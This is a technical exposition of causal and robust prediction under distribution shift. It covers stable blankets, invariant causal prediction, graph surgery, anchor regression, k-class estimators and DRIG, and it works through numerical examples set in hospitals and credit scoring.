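Temperature plus the fever reducer gives a noisy reading of severity, and using it halves the error in every column. Temperature alone is risky because a low reading may mean a mild infection or a large dose of the fever reducer, and how often each is the cause varies between hospitals. Adding the marker gives the lowest error in training, but the predictor gives the marker a weight of 1/3, so a machine that reads 6 units high shifts each estimate by 2 and adds 4 to the squared error. This error grows without limit as the machine's drift increases.

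### Constructing the stable blanket

The third row of the table uses the stable blanket, a set that Pfister and colleagues introduced in 2021 and Kühne and colleagues build on. The designer first forbids the outcome's direct effects that are intervention targets, along with everything downstream of them. The stable blanket consists of the outcome's direct causes, its remaining direct effects, and the other direct causes of those remaining effects.

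Kühne and colleagues illustrate this with a graph of five covariates, in which $X_1$ and $X_4$ are the targets. $X_1$ directly causes the outcome, which directly causes $X_3$ and $X_4$, and $X_5$ is downstream of $X_4$.

1. $X_4$ is both a direct effect and a target, so it is forbidden. $X_5$ is forbidden as well, because a change in $X_4$ passes on to it.
2. $X_1$ enters the blanket as a direct cause. It is a target too, but a change in its distribution leaves the outcome's mechanism as it was.
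3. $X_3$ enters as a direct effect that no intervention reaches.
4. The other direct causes of $X_3$ enter with it, for the reason that the fever reducer had to accompany temperature.

The result is $\{X_1,X_2,X_3\}$. The arrow from $X_2$ into $X_4$ would not be enough to put $X_2$ in the blanket without another arrow from $X_2$ into the outcome or $X_3$.

Kühne and colleagues prove that, among all predictors that avoid the forbidden covariates, the one based on the stable blanket has the smallest risk in every environment. The causal predictor, which uses only the direct causes, also avoids these covariates, so it never has lower risk than the stable blanket predictor, whatever the interventions are. This is stronger than a worst-case result, which would allow the causal predictor to have lower risk in some environments.

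The graph implies that the outcome's distribution given the blanket is the same in every environment, and that the other permitted covariates add no information about the outcome once the blanket is known. In every environment, the blanket predictor is therefore the conditional mean of the outcome given all the permitted covariates, and no function of those covariates has a smaller expected squared error. The same holds for the Brier score, the logarithmic loss and any other loss whose expected value is smallest when the forecast equals the mean.

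The designer doesn't have to foresee every new arrow that an intervention might add. For example, the mechanism of $X_4$ might come to depend on $X_1$ and $X_3$ if doctors started to consult more of a patient's record. Kühne and colleagues show that the blanket stays the same as long as new arrows point only into targets, start from covariates that are not forbidden, and create no cycle. If a target comes to depend on a forbidden covariate, the blanket can shrink, and a predictor based on the old blanket may no longer be invariant.

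### When people respond to the predictor

Some shifts happen because people react to a prediction. American lenders must consider accounts that an applicant shares with a spouse, but credit records do not show which shared accounts belong to spouses. Credit scores therefore used to count every account on which an applicant was an authorised user, and companies began to sell places on strangers' well-kept accounts. Kühne and colleagues cite an estimate that being added to one such account moves 28% of "subprime" borrowers into a higher credit segment, although it does not improve their ability to repay. In 2007, the score developer FICO announced that its next model would ignore authorised-user accounts. After warnings that this might break the rules on spouses, it reduced the accounts' weight instead.

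Kühne and colleagues model such cases as a prediction-intervention game. A leader publishes a predictor, and a follower who has seen it chooses an intervention that serves the follower's own aims. The leader wants the predictor's error to be small after that intervention. The worst-case risk over all permitted interventions is an upper bound on this error whatever the follower's aims, but the bound can be loose because the follower may not be trying to make the predictor fail.

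The stable blanket does at least as well as the direct causes against a follower who wants the leader's error to be as large as possible, because the blanket's risk is no higher in any environment. The same is true against a follower who wants a high (or low) average prediction and pays a cost for each change, like the borrower who buys a place on an account. For any predictor based on an invariant set, the average prediction in an environment equals the average outcome there. This follower gets the same reward from either predictor for every intervention and therefore makes the same choice against both, and the blanket's error is no larger at that choice.

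If the follower has a different aim, the causal predictor can do better than the blanket predictor. In one example, an intervention would lower the blanket predictor's Brier score from 0.25 to 0. But the follower wants to keep the average squared prediction small, and so intervenes only when the leader uses the causal predictor. The leader therefore scores 0.22 with the causal predictor and 0.25 with the blanket predictor.

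### Can the forbidden covariates ever help?

The comparison so far has left out predictors that use forbidden covariates. Kühne and colleagues give two conditions, either of which ensures that no predictor, including these, has a smaller worst-case risk than the stable blanket.

The first condition is that for every environment in the uncertainty set, there is another with the same distribution of the blanket covariates, in which the forbidden covariates give no further information about the outcome once the permitted ones are known. This condition is modelled on the confounding-removing interventions of earlier work. The proof then follows that of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, except that the uncertainty set comes from the allowed interventions and does not depend on the chosen covariates. The condition also holds in a weaker form, in which increasingly strong interventions approach such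 an environment without reaching it. It can fail when the set contains only limited shifts, since a marker that drifts by a few units still gives some information about severity.

The second condition is easier to check and implies the first. Any direct effect of the outcome that lies downstream of an intervened direct effect must also be intervened on. For every environment, the set must also contain one in which independent noise replaces all the intervened direct effects and the other mechanisms are unchanged. The infection example meets this condition if the set includes the machine that prints random readings, because the marker is the only intervened effect and nothing lies downstream of it. No predictor can then have a worst-case risk below 0.50.

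Their counterexample violates the requirement on the graph. It can be read as a story about two medical tests. Half of the patients are infected ($Y=1$) and the rest are not ($Y=0$). A doctor orders one of the two tests, where $X_2$ indicates which test and $X_1$ is its result. The first test ($X_2=0$) is always right, and the second ($X_2=1$) is wrong with probability $p$, here 0.1. The doctor's choice may depend on whether the patient is infected, and it may vary in any way between hospitals.

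The choice of test is an intervened effect of the outcome, so it is forbidden, as is the test result, which is downstream of that choice. The outcome has no direct causes among the covariates, so the stable blanket is empty. The stable blanket predictor therefore gives every patient a probability of 1/2 and has a Brier score of 0.25.

Now consider a predictor that trusts the first test completely and, after the second, forecasts 0.9 for a positive result and 0.1 for a negative one. Its error is 0 for patients who take the first test. For the others, the expected error is

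$$0.9\times0.1^2+0.1\times0.9^2=0.09.$$

The score is therefore at most 0.09 whatever policy the doctors adopt. The stable blanket leaves out a test result that is right at least nine times in ten, because the decision to order the test might change, even though the tests themselves do not.

Kühne and colleagues prove that, in regression with squared error, every graph that breaks the requirement has some model for which the stable blanket is not worst-case optimal, and that every graph has some model for which it is. If the requirement fails, the graph alone therefore doesn't determine whether the stable blanket is worst-case optimal for a particular model.

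### Graph surgery

The better predictor in the testing example can be found systematically. In training, the probability of infection given both covariates is proportional to $p(y)\,p(x_2\mid y)\,p(x_1\mid y,x_2)$. Only the middle factor, the doctors' choice, can change. Leaving it out gives

$$P(y\mid x_1,\mathrm{do}(x_2))\ \propto\ p(y)\,p(x_1\mid y,x_2),$$

where $\mathrm{do}(x_2)$ means that somebody sets the test to $x_2$ regardless of the patient's condition. After the second test, the formula gives 0.9 for a positive result and 0.1 for a negative one, the same forecasts as before.

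The graph surgery estimator of Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria deletes the arrows into every variable whose mechanism may change and predicts from the resulting interventional distribution. It can help when no ordinary conditional distribution that uses the covariates is stable. In their lung cancer example, smoking is a hidden confounder. The probability of cancer given aspirin use depends on how the hospital prescribes aspirin, and so does the probability given chest pain alone, because aspirin relieves pain. The estimator instead uses $p(\text{cancer})\,p(\text{pain}\mid\text{cancer},\text{aspirin})$, which has no prescribing term, and both of its terms can be estimated without knowing who smokes.

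With hidden confounders, the training data do not always determine the interventional distribution. The algorithm therefore tries different sets of conditioning variables, keeps those for which the distribution can be computed from the training data, and selects the set with the lowest loss on held-out training data. According to Kühne and colleagues, conditioning on all the remaining covariates gives the stable blanket predictor if there are no hidden variables and the graph meets the stable blanket's requirement.

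They also show that the selection rule can choose a predictor with a higher worst-case risk. In their example the outcome is $-1$, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and one covariate is informative only when a second covariate, which can change, switches it on. The surgery predictor has a training error of 0.25, against 0.67 for the stable blanket, so the rule selects it. In another permitted environment, where the second covariate switches the information on only when the outcome is 0, the surgery predictor's error rises to 0.75 while the blanket's stays at 0.67. The worst-case guarantees that Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria proved do not cover this case. An estimator can therefore be stable, in that its formula omits every changing mechanism, without having the smallest worst-case risk.

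Searching all the conditioning sets also takes time exponential in the number of covariates. Lee, Rahman and Kocaoglu (2023) replaced the search with a greedy algorithm that runs in polynomial time, but they did not prove that the predictor it returns is worst-case optimal.

Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, who proposed marking individual unstable arrows, arranged stable distributions in a hierarchy according to which of three operations produces them. The simplest operation is conditioning on suitable covariates. The second, intervening on a variable, deletes all the arrows into it. The third uses a counterfactual, the value the variable would have taken without the unstable arrow, and so keeps the information from the other arrows into that variable. Computing a counterfactual, however, generally requires knowing the variable's equation as well as the graph.

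Hidden confounders make it harder to choose covariates even before any surgery. If a target is a direct cause of the outcome and also shares a hidden confounder with it, there may be no invariant set, as in the example with the slope of 2. Other graphs have several. Kühne and colleagues describe one in which the sets $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_2,X_3\}$ are both invariant but cannot be merged. The first set has an error of 0.20 when the outcome has a strong effect on $X_1$ and 0.80 when the effect is weaker, while the second has an error of 0.75 in both cases. The graph is the same in both, so data are needed to tell which set predicts better.

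### When the graph is unknown

Data from several environments can also partly replace the graph. Invariant causal prediction (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2016) tests, for every subset of the covariates, whether the outcome's distribution given that subset differs between environments. It returns the covariates that belong to all the accepted subsets. If the set of direct causes is invariant, a test at the 5% level rejects it at most 5% of the time. Otherwise, the method returns only direct causes.

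Suppose the training hospitals differ in age, dosing, use of the fever reducer and marker machines. With enough data, the test accepts $\{A,D\}$, $\{A,D,K\}$ and $\{A,D,K,W\}$. Their intersection, $\{A,D\}$, correctly identifies the direct causes, but predicting from it alone discards the information in the temperature. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues point out a more extreme case. If all the environments are identical, every subset passes, including the empty one, so the method predicts from no covariates.

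They therefore use the accepted subsets differently:

1. For each subset, regress the outcome on its covariates using the pooled training data.
2. Compute the prediction errors on held-out data and test whether their distribution is the same in every environment. For Gaussian data a comparison of variances is enough, and for other data they use a kernel-based test.
3. Among the subsets that pass, choose the one with the smallest error on the held-out data.

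In the hospital example this selects $\{A,D,K,W\}$, the stable blanket. Kühne and colleagues show that the stable blanket is always a most predictive invariant subset when invariance holds across every environment in the uncertainty set and every independence in the data follows from the graph. With finite data, choosing the level of the test involves a trade-off. At a very low level, the test accepts almost every subset, so the method behaves like a regression on all covariates. At a very high level, it rejects almost all of them.

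In simulations with six covariates, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues found that the method matched a regression on the true direct causes once it had more than five training environments. Searching over subsets of covariates took 0.07 seconds with six covariates and 1.6 seconds with ten. With thirty there are over a billion subsets, so they either screened the covariates first or searched greedily, adding or removing one covariate at a time. The greedy search has no theoretical guarantee.

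Choosing a single subset makes the predictor sensitive to one mistaken test. Stabilised regression, also from Pfister and colleagues, averages predictions from several subsets. It keeps the subsets that pass the invariance test, then discards any that predict clearly worse than the best of these, with a cut-off set by resampling the training data. Kühne and colleagues adapted the method to classification, giving the remaining subsets equal weight, and tried it on a laboratory light tunnel.

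### Why invariance in training may not last

All of these methods test for invariance across the training environments. The minimax theorem also assumes invariance in the test environment, and Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that this assumption cannot be checked using training data. They believe that nothing useful can be said about an unseen environment without some assumption of this kind.

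If the training hospitals all use the same marker machine, the relation between severity and marker is the same in each of them, and the set of all five covariates passes the test. This set also has the smallest error, 0.33, so the selection rule picks it. When the rural hospital's machine reads 6 units high, the error rises to 4.33. More records from the training hospitals would increase confidence in this selection without making it safer. Invariant causal prediction would still return $\{A,D\}$, because these covariates are in every accepted subset.

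Rojas-Carulla and colleagues observed this in a simulation where they intervened on zero to three of the covariates that were not direct causes. Their method usually excluded the covariates that had shifted in training and kept the others. With no interventions, it kept every covariate. A designer who knows the graph and expects the laboratory to change can exclude the marker even without data from a second machine.

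Predictors that combine covariates can rely more subtly on a pattern in the training environments. Kühne and colleagues give an example in which two covariates drift by the same amount in every training environment, and only one of them responds to the outcome. Their difference cancels the drift, so a predictor based on it has the same error, 0.67, in all of these environments. The stable blanket is empty, and predicting from it gives an error of 1. If an intervention then replaces the first covariate with noise while the second drifts by 6 units, the error of the difference-based predictor rises to 5.2. A test for invariant subsets would have rejected any subset containing the first covariate if the drift had varied enough in training to be detected.

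Even if a subset of covariates stays invariant, a predictor fitted on it can still be inaccurate outside the range of the training data. If the oldest patient in the records was 85, the outcome's mechanism may well hold for a patient of 90, but the data don't show what outcome to expect at that age. The linear version of the theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the relationship follows the same straight line beyond the data. In nonlinear simulations, Kühne and colleagues found that the follower could raise the error by moving covariates to regions where the fitted function was inaccurate, and that larger training samples reduced this effect.

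For uses that call for caution, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues suggest keeping every accepted subset and reporting the whole range of predictions. If a subset remains invariant in the new environment, the range includes its prediction with a probability set by the test's level. In the rural hospital, predictions from subsets with the marker would differ from predictions from those without it, and doctors would see the wide range as a warning before anyone had measured an error.

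## Which predictor is best when changes are limited in size?

When changes are limited in size, another predictor can have a smaller worst-case risk than the causal predictor or the stable blanket. In the earlier example with correlated noise, calculating the best slope for each limit required knowing the equations and the noise covariance. Rothenhäusler and colleagues showed how to find the best compromise in linear models from data alone, using a method called anchor regression. The data must include an anchor, which is a measured variable that nothing else in the model causes and whose variation shows the directions in which distributions shift.

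### The model and the objective

Suppose the city hospital's patients come from two districts, one further away than the other. Let $X$ be the delay between a patient's first symptoms and admission, $Y$ the severity of the infection, and $H$ the patient's frailty, which nobody recorded. The anchor $A$, which no longer stands for age, is 1 for the far district and $-1$ for the near one. Half of the patients live in each. The following equations are an example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, though the story about the districts is not theirs:

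$$H:=\varepsilon_H,\qquad X:=A+H+\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y:=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y.$$

The noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Frail patients arrive later and have worse infections, so frailty is a hidden confounder.

The general model allows any number of covariates, anchors and hidden variables:

$$\begin{pmatrix}X\\Y\\H\end{pmatrix}=B\begin{pmatrix}X\\Y\\H\end{pmatrix}+\varepsilon+MA.$$

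The matrix $B$ contains the effects of the variables on one another, and $M$ contains the effects of the anchors $A$. The noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of $A$, and $X$ and $Y$ have mean zero in training. The variables may affect one another in loops, as long as the equations have a unique solution. At test time, a shift intervention replaces the term $MA$ with a vector $v$ and leaves everything else unchanged. The designer doesn't need to know $B$ or $M$.

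A linear predictor with coefficients $b$ leaves a residual, $R_b=Y-X^\top b$. Write $P_AR_b$ for the part of it that a linear regression on the anchors explains. In the example, this is the average residual in the patient's district. Anchor regression chooses the $b$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R_b-P_AR_b)^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_AR_b)^2\big],$$

where $\gamma$ is the strength parameter. At $\gamma=1$ the two terms add up to the ordinary mean squared error, so the method is the same as least squares. At $\gamma=0$ it ignores the differences between districts and fits only the variation within them. As $\gamma$ grows, it pushes the average residual in each district towards zero.

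In the example, the residual is

$$Y-bX=(1-b)A+(3-b)H+(1-b)\varepsilon_X+\varepsilon_Y.$$

Only the first term depends on the district, so the objective is $(3-b)^2+(1-b)^2+1+\gamma(1-b)^2$. Its minimum is at

$$b=\frac{4+\gamma}{2+\gamma},$$

which gives 2 at $\gamma=0$, 5/3 for least squares and 9/7 at $\gamma=5$. In the limit the slope is 1, the coefficient of delay in the mechanism for severity.

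### Why the penalty equals the effect of the worst shift

Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that for every $b$, the objective equals a worst-case risk:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R_b-P_AR_b)^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_AR_b)^2\big]=\sup_{v\in C^\gamma}\mathbb{E}_v\big[(Y-X^\top b)^2\big].$$

The set $C^\gamma$ contains every shift $v$ with $vv^\top\preceq\gamma M\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]M^\top$. This condition means that for any vector of weights $w$,

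$$(w^\top v)^2\le\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(w^\top MA)^2\big].$$

For any combination of variables, the square of its shift is at most $\gamma$ times the mean square of the anchors' effect on that combination in training. In the example, $C^\gamma$ contains the shifts $t$ of the delay with $t^2\le\gamma$. At $\gamma=5$, the patients of a new hospital may all arrive up to $\sqrt5\approx2.24$ units later than average, compared with 1 unit later for those of the far district.

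The proof has three steps:

1. Because the model is linear, each variable is a weighted sum of noise terms and shifts. The residual is therefore $w^\top(\varepsilon+v)$, with weights that depend on $b$ and $B$ but not on the shift.
2. The noise has mean zero and is independent of the shift, so squaring the residual and averaging leaves no cross term. The risk is $\mathbb{E}[(w^\top\varepsilon)^2]+(w^\top v)^2$.
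3. The largest value of the second term over $C^\gamma$ is $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[(w^\top MA)^2]$, and some shift in the set reaches it. In training the residual is $w^\top\varepsilon+w^\top MA$. The anchors explain the second part and none of the first, so the sum of the two terms is the objective.

The equality holds for every $b$, so the designer can also use it to compute the worst-case risk of a linear predictor someone else fitted. The result also covers shifts that differ randomly between patients, if their mean square stays within the same bound.

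Other kinds of shift lead to other penalties. If the test hospital measures each covariate with extra, independent error of variance at most $\gamma$, the recorded values change but the outcome does not, so the expected squared error rises by at most $\gamma\sum_kb_k^2$. Ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks coefficients towards zero, minimises this worst-case error. In the anchor model, however, shifts pass from one variable to the next, including the outcome, and protecting against them may require a larger coefficient.

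### The example in numbers

If every patient's delay shifts by $t$, the expected squared error is

$$(3-b)^2+(1-b)^2(1+t^2)+1.$$

The table gives this error for four predictors. The column for $t^2=1$ is also the training error, because $A$ is always 1 or $-1$.

| $\gamma$ | Slope $b$ | $t^2=0$ | $t^2=1$ (training) | $t^2=5$ | $t^2=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 23.00 |
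| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 12.11 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.43 | 5.65 |
| No limit (causal) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Least squares already gives some protection here, because the training data mix two districts with different delays. It is the minimax predictor for shifts up to the size of those in training. For a hospital where nothing shifts, the predictor is the one with $\gamma=0$.

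The causal predictor does better than least squares once $t^2$ exceeds 4, meaning patients arrive more than two units late. It does better than the $\gamma=5$ predictor only once $t^2$ exceeds 12. The $\gamma=5$ predictor has the smallest error of the four in the table when $t^2$ is between 2.2 and 12, a range that extends well past the limit for which it is optimal. Its training error is 12% higher than that of least squares, while the causal predictor's is 36% higher.

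Choosing $\gamma$ means judging how large future shifts may be, although under Gaussian assumptions $\gamma$ also corresponds to a quantile of the error across values of the anchor. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (2026) describes a variant for shifts that seldom occur.

### Computing the predictor

Anchor regression needs no special software. The designer transforms the data and then runs least squares. If $\mathbf{X}$ and $\mathbf{Y}$ contain the centred training records and $\Pi_{\mathbf{A}}$ is the matrix that replaces each value with its linear prediction from the anchors, the transformed data are

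$$\tilde{\mathbf{X}}=\mathbf{X}+(\sqrt\gamma-1)\Pi_{\mathbf{A}}\mathbf{X},\qquad\tilde{\mathbf{Y}}=\mathbf{Y}+(\sqrt\gamma-1)\Pi_{\mathbf{A}}\mathbf{Y}.$$

With two districts, this multiplies each district's average by $\sqrt\gamma$ and doesn't change the differences between patients in the same district. At $\gamma=5$, average delays of 1 and $-1$ become 2.24 and $-2.24$, and the gap between the average severities grows by the same factor. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe the result as artificial data from a stronger intervention. The predictor uses only $X$, so the new hospital doesn't have to record the anchor.

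They warn that the p-values and confidence intervals from this regression are not valid in general, because of possible confounding. When there are more covariates than records, they add a lasso penalty, which sets many coefficients to zero. For this version with separate groups as anchors, they bound how far the fitted predictor's worst-case risk exceeds the minimum. Under technical conditions, the excess is of order

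$$\frac{s\,(\log d+\log m)}{n_{\min}},$$

where $s$ is the number of nonzero coefficients in the ideal predictor, $d$ the number of covariates, $m$ the number of groups and $n_{\min}$ the size of the smallest group. A million records from the near district therefore do not improve the bound if the far one supplied only fifty. This analysis gives each group equal weight, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues usually recommend for groups of very different sizes, since otherwise a few groups can dominate the penalty.

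### Anchors that affect frailty or severity

The model lets anchors act on hidden confounders and on the outcome itself. Suppose the districts are equally far from the hospital but the patients in one are frailer, so that

$$H:=A+\varepsilon_H,\qquad X:=H+\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y:=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y.$$

The best slope is now $(4+3\gamma)/(2+\gamma)$, which rises from 7/3 for least squares towards 3 as $\gamma$ grows. When everyone's frailty goes up by $t$, delays go up by $t$ and severity by $3t$, so the errors of a predictor with slope 3 stay the same.

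At $t^2=5$, the $\gamma=5$ predictor has the lowest error, 4.43, compared with 5 for the predictor with slope 3 and 5.44 for least squares. The predictor with slope 1, which uses the direct effect of delay, has an error of 25. Even with no shift in frailty, its error is 5, the same as with slope 3 and higher than that of least squares (3.22) or the $\gamma=5$ predictor (4.02). In a similar example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the direct causal effect also did worse than least squares and the $\gamma=5$ predictor at every size of shift. The minimax result for the causal predictor covers interventions on the covariates, and a change in frailty is not one of these.

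An anchor may also act on the outcome. If a more dangerous strain circulates in one district, the uncertainty set includes hospitals where that strain is even more common. The earlier sets excluded such changes because they kept the outcome's mechanism fixed. Including them helps only if some covariate reflects them, as a blood marker that rises with severity would. Anchor regression would rely on that marker more as $\gamma$ grew. The delay before admission doesn't depend on the strain, so if the strain is the only difference between the districts, the average residuals differ by the same amount whatever the slope on delay, and the penalty adds the same quantity to every predictor's risk.

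As $\gamma$ grows, the smallest worst-case risk stays bounded only if some $b$ makes the anchor-explained part of the residual zero. With such a $b$, the residual has the same distribution under shifts of any size in the anchors' directions. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* includes the same condition in its description of anchor regression. The designer can test the condition by checking that adding the column of covariances between the anchors and $Y$ to the matrix of covariances between the anchors and $X$ does not raise the matrix's rank. The condition holds if there are at least as many covariates as anchors and the original matrix has full rank. It fails in the strain example, where the delay has no covariance with the district but severity does.

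### Instrumental variables and k-class estimators

Economists have long used variables like $A$, called instrumental variables, to estimate causal effects. An instrumental variable affects a covariate and is linked to the outcome only through that covariate. In the first version of the example, the district is a valid instrument for delay. Two-stage least squares, the standard method, uses only the variation in delay that comes from the instrument. The districts differ by 2 in average delay and by 2 in average severity, so the method correctly estimates the effect as 2/2 = 1. In the version with frailty, they differ by 2 in delay and by 6 in severity, so the estimate is 6/2 = 3. This is the right slope for predicting severity under large shifts in frailty, but it is wrong as an estimate of the effect of delay.

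When the two-stage solution is unique, anchor regression approaches it as $\gamma$ grows. If the instrument is invalid, anchor regression can no longer recover the causal effect, but its guarantee for prediction still holds. No other variable in the model can cause the anchor, however. For example, hospital choice could not serve as an anchor if patients with severe infections chose the better hospital.

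In 1958 the econometrician Henri Theil introduced the k-class estimators, a family with a parameter $\kappa$ that gives least squares at 0 and two-stage least squares at 1. Jakobsen and Peters (2020), in *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE*, show that when no anchor serves as a predictor, a k-class estimator with $\kappa<1$ is the same as anchor regression with

$$\gamma=\frac{1}{1-\kappa}.$$

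The predictor with $\gamma=5$ is thus a k-class estimator with $\kappa=0.8$. If $\kappa$ is fixed below 1, the estimate generally doesn't converge to the causal effect as the sample grows, and econometricians have debated whether such estimators are useful. The equivalence gives them a use, because it means they minimise worst-case risk over bounded shifts. Jakobsen and Peters also extended this guarantee to predictors that use some of the anchors as inputs. The guarantee does not apply when the estimator computes $\kappa$ from the data, as several popular k-class methods do.

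Their estimator, PULSE (p-uncorrelated least squares estimator), is one of these. It chooses the coefficient with the smallest training error among those for which a statistical test does not reject the hypothesis that the residual is uncorrelated with the anchors. In practice, the algorithm raises the penalty until the test stops rejecting. If the test rejects every coefficient, the method warns that an assumption may be wrong.

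PULSE is a consistent estimator of the causal effect when the instruments are valid and sufficient to identify it. With weak instruments, which hardly affect the covariates, two-stage least squares estimates vary widely from sample to sample. The test then accepts many coefficients, so PULSE stays closer to ordinary least squares. This made it more accurate than two-stage least squares in several of Jakobsen and Peters's simulations.

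PULSE selects a penalty whose strength depends on the sample size. In the delay example, if the sample averages and covariances equaled their true values, a test at the 5% level would imply a $\gamma$ of about 3 with 100 patients and about 13 with 1,000. Neither number depends on how much later patients will arrive at the next hospital, so a designer who wants protection against shifts of a given size should set $\gamma$ directly.

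Sometimes the choice of $\gamma$ makes no difference. If the solution at $\gamma=0$ equals the limit as $\gamma\to\infty$, every solution in between is the same too. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call this anchor stability. If the anchors also explain none of the residual for some coefficient vector $b$, the predictor has the same error under every shift in the anchors' directions. Under further assumptions, including that there are no feedback loops and that an anchor acts on every covariate, the coefficients are then the covariates' total causal effects, and no hidden confounder affects both the covariates and the outcome.

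This causal reading also requires that no effects cancel exactly. Suppose the far district's patients live further away and are also frailer, by one unit each: $H:=A+\varepsilon_H$ and $X:=A+H+\varepsilon_X$, with severity as before. The part of the residual explained by the anchor is then $(4-2b)A$, and the slope is 2 for every $\gamma$, even though the causal effect of delay is still 1 and frailty still confounds it.

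### Other kinds of outcome

Squared error suits an outcome such as a severity score. It doesn't suit survival times when some patients are still alive at the end of the study, or ordered categories such as mild, moderate and severe. Kook, Sick and Bühlmann (2021), in *Distributional Anchor Regression*, extend the method to such outcomes by predicting the outcome's whole distribution. They model it as

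$$F(y\mid x)=F_Z\big(h(y\mid x)\big),$$

where $F_Z$ is a fixed distribution function, such as the normal or the logistic, and $h$ is an increasing function of $y$ whose shape comes from the data.

The objective replaces the squared error with the negative log-likelihood, which is large when the model gave low probability to what happened. It also needs a substitute for the residual. Kook and colleagues add an intercept to the model, fix it at zero and ask how fast each patient's log-likelihood would rise if it increased. This rate is the score residual $r_i$. The objective is then

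$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_i+\frac{\xi}{n}\,\|\Pi_{\mathbf{A}}r\|^2,$$

where $\ell_i$ is patient $i$'s log-likelihood and $\xi\ge0$ sets the strength of the penalty.

In logistic regression, the score residual is the outcome (0 or 1) minus the predicted probability. In a parametric version of the Cox model for survival times, it is the number of deaths (0 or 1) minus the patient's estimated cumulative hazard, which is the risk accumulated during follow-up. If that hazard is 0.3, a patient who died has a residual of 0.7, and one who was alive when last seen has a residual of $-0.3$. A large $\xi$ stops the model from systematically underestimating deaths in one hospital and overestimating them in another. For normal linear regression with constant variance, the objective is equivalent to ordinary anchor regression with $\xi=(\gamma-1)/2$.

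This more general method loses some of anchor regression's guarantees. The proof for anchor regression relied on expanding a square, and no comparable equality links the new objective to a worst-case risk. Kook and colleagues instead prove a result for the limit of large $\xi$. If the average score residual depends linearly on the anchors, as it always does when the anchors are separate groups, then in this limit the average is the same whatever value an intervention gives the anchors. The spread and shape of the residuals' distribution may still change, whereas in linear anchor regression the whole distribution can stay the same. The method also does not recover the causal effect in general, even if the anchors are valid instruments.

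### Where the protection stops

The uncertainty set contains only shifts in the directions that the anchors produced in training. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example in which one anchor moves a covariate by 1 and a hidden confounder by 2, so the set contains only shifts that keep this ratio. In the two-district example, if the far district's patients live one unit further away and are two units frailer, the slope approaches 7/3 as $\gamma$ grows. A predictor with that slope has an error of 3.22 in any hospital that keeps the ratio, however remote it is. But if patients arrive later without being any frailer, its error at $t^2=5$ is 12.11, compared with 5 for the causal predictor. Raising $\gamma$ doesn't help, because this shift is outside the set at every strength.

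A second anchor that affects only distance would let the two shifts vary separately. But Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise against adding every available anchor, because an anchor for shifts that will not occur at test time can make the predictor too conservative.

The guarantee also depends on linearity. Schneider, Goshtasbpour and Perez-Cruz (2023), in *Anchor Data Augmentation*, point out that the data transformation does not preserve a nonlinear relation between covariates and outcome. Suppose the outcome is exactly $X^3$ and two groups have $X$ values of 1 and 3, and $-1$ and $-3$. At $\gamma=4$, the transformation doubles each group's average. In the first group, it moves the covariate values to 3 and 5 and the outcomes from 1 and 27 to 15 and 41. The true outcomes at 3 and 5 would be 27 and 125, so least squares would fit data that no intervention on $X$ could have produced. Schneider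 and colleagues rescale the transformed data to keep points near the curve, which works approximately if each group covers a narrow range.

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) keeps the anchor objective but replaces the linear predictor with a flexible model made of many small decision trees fitted in sequence (boosted trees). Rothenhäusler and colleagues had suggested nonlinear versions and expected them to behave much like the linear one, but noted that the set of interventions such a predictor protects against is harder to describe.

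Even in a linear model, many changes are not shifts. If the rural hospital admits frail patients first, the effect of frailty on delay changes. This changes $B$, and in general no vector $v$ reproduces that change. The anchor penalty is also unaffected by differences in spread. If both districts had the same average delay, frailty and severity but delays varied more in one, the average residual would be zero in both districts for every slope. Anchor regression would then return the least-squares predictor for any $\gamma$, even though the records show that the distribution of delays can change.

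## How can differences among training environments define the set?

The average squared error reflects differences in spread among environments, which anchor regression's penalty misses. If the slope on delay is wrong, the squared error is larger wherever delays are more spread out. Shen and colleagues build on this fact in a method called Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients (DRIG), which uses the differences among training environments to set both the directions and the relative sizes of the changes it guards against.

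### The model and its protected set

Let the vector $Z^e$ contain the covariates and the outcome in environment $e$. The model is

$$Z^e=BZ^e+\varepsilon^e.$$

The effects in $B$ are the same in every environment, but the noise $\varepsilon^e$, which includes hidden causes such as frailty, may differ in mean, spread or correlation. The matrix $S^e=\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^e\varepsilon^{e\top}]$ contains the mean squares of the noise terms and the means of their products. These moments are not centered, so $S^e$ grows when the mean of the noise moves away from zero or when the noise becomes more variable.

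DRIG assumes that one environment, numbered 0, is a reference with $S^0\preceq S^e$ for every $e$, so any weighted combination of the noise terms has a mean square no larger in the reference than in any other environment. A hospital's records from before a series of changes might qualify. The designer can check the assumption without knowing $B$, because it holds exactly when the second-moment matrices of the recorded variables are ordered the same way.

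Let $R_e(b)$ be the expected squared error in environment $e$ of the linear predictor with coefficients $b$, and let the weights $\omega^e$ sum to one. DRIG minimises

$$R_0(b)+\gamma\sum_e\omega^e\big(R_e(b)-R_0(b)\big),$$

the reference risk plus $\gamma$ times the average excess risk. At $\gamma=0$ this is least squares on the reference environment alone, and at $\gamma=1$ it is least squares on the pooled data.

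In a test hospital with the same $B$ and noise $v$, the largest possible risk equals this objective if the uncertainty set contains every $v$ with

$$\mathbb{E}[vv^\top]\preceq S^0+\gamma\sum_e\omega^e(S^e-S^0).$$

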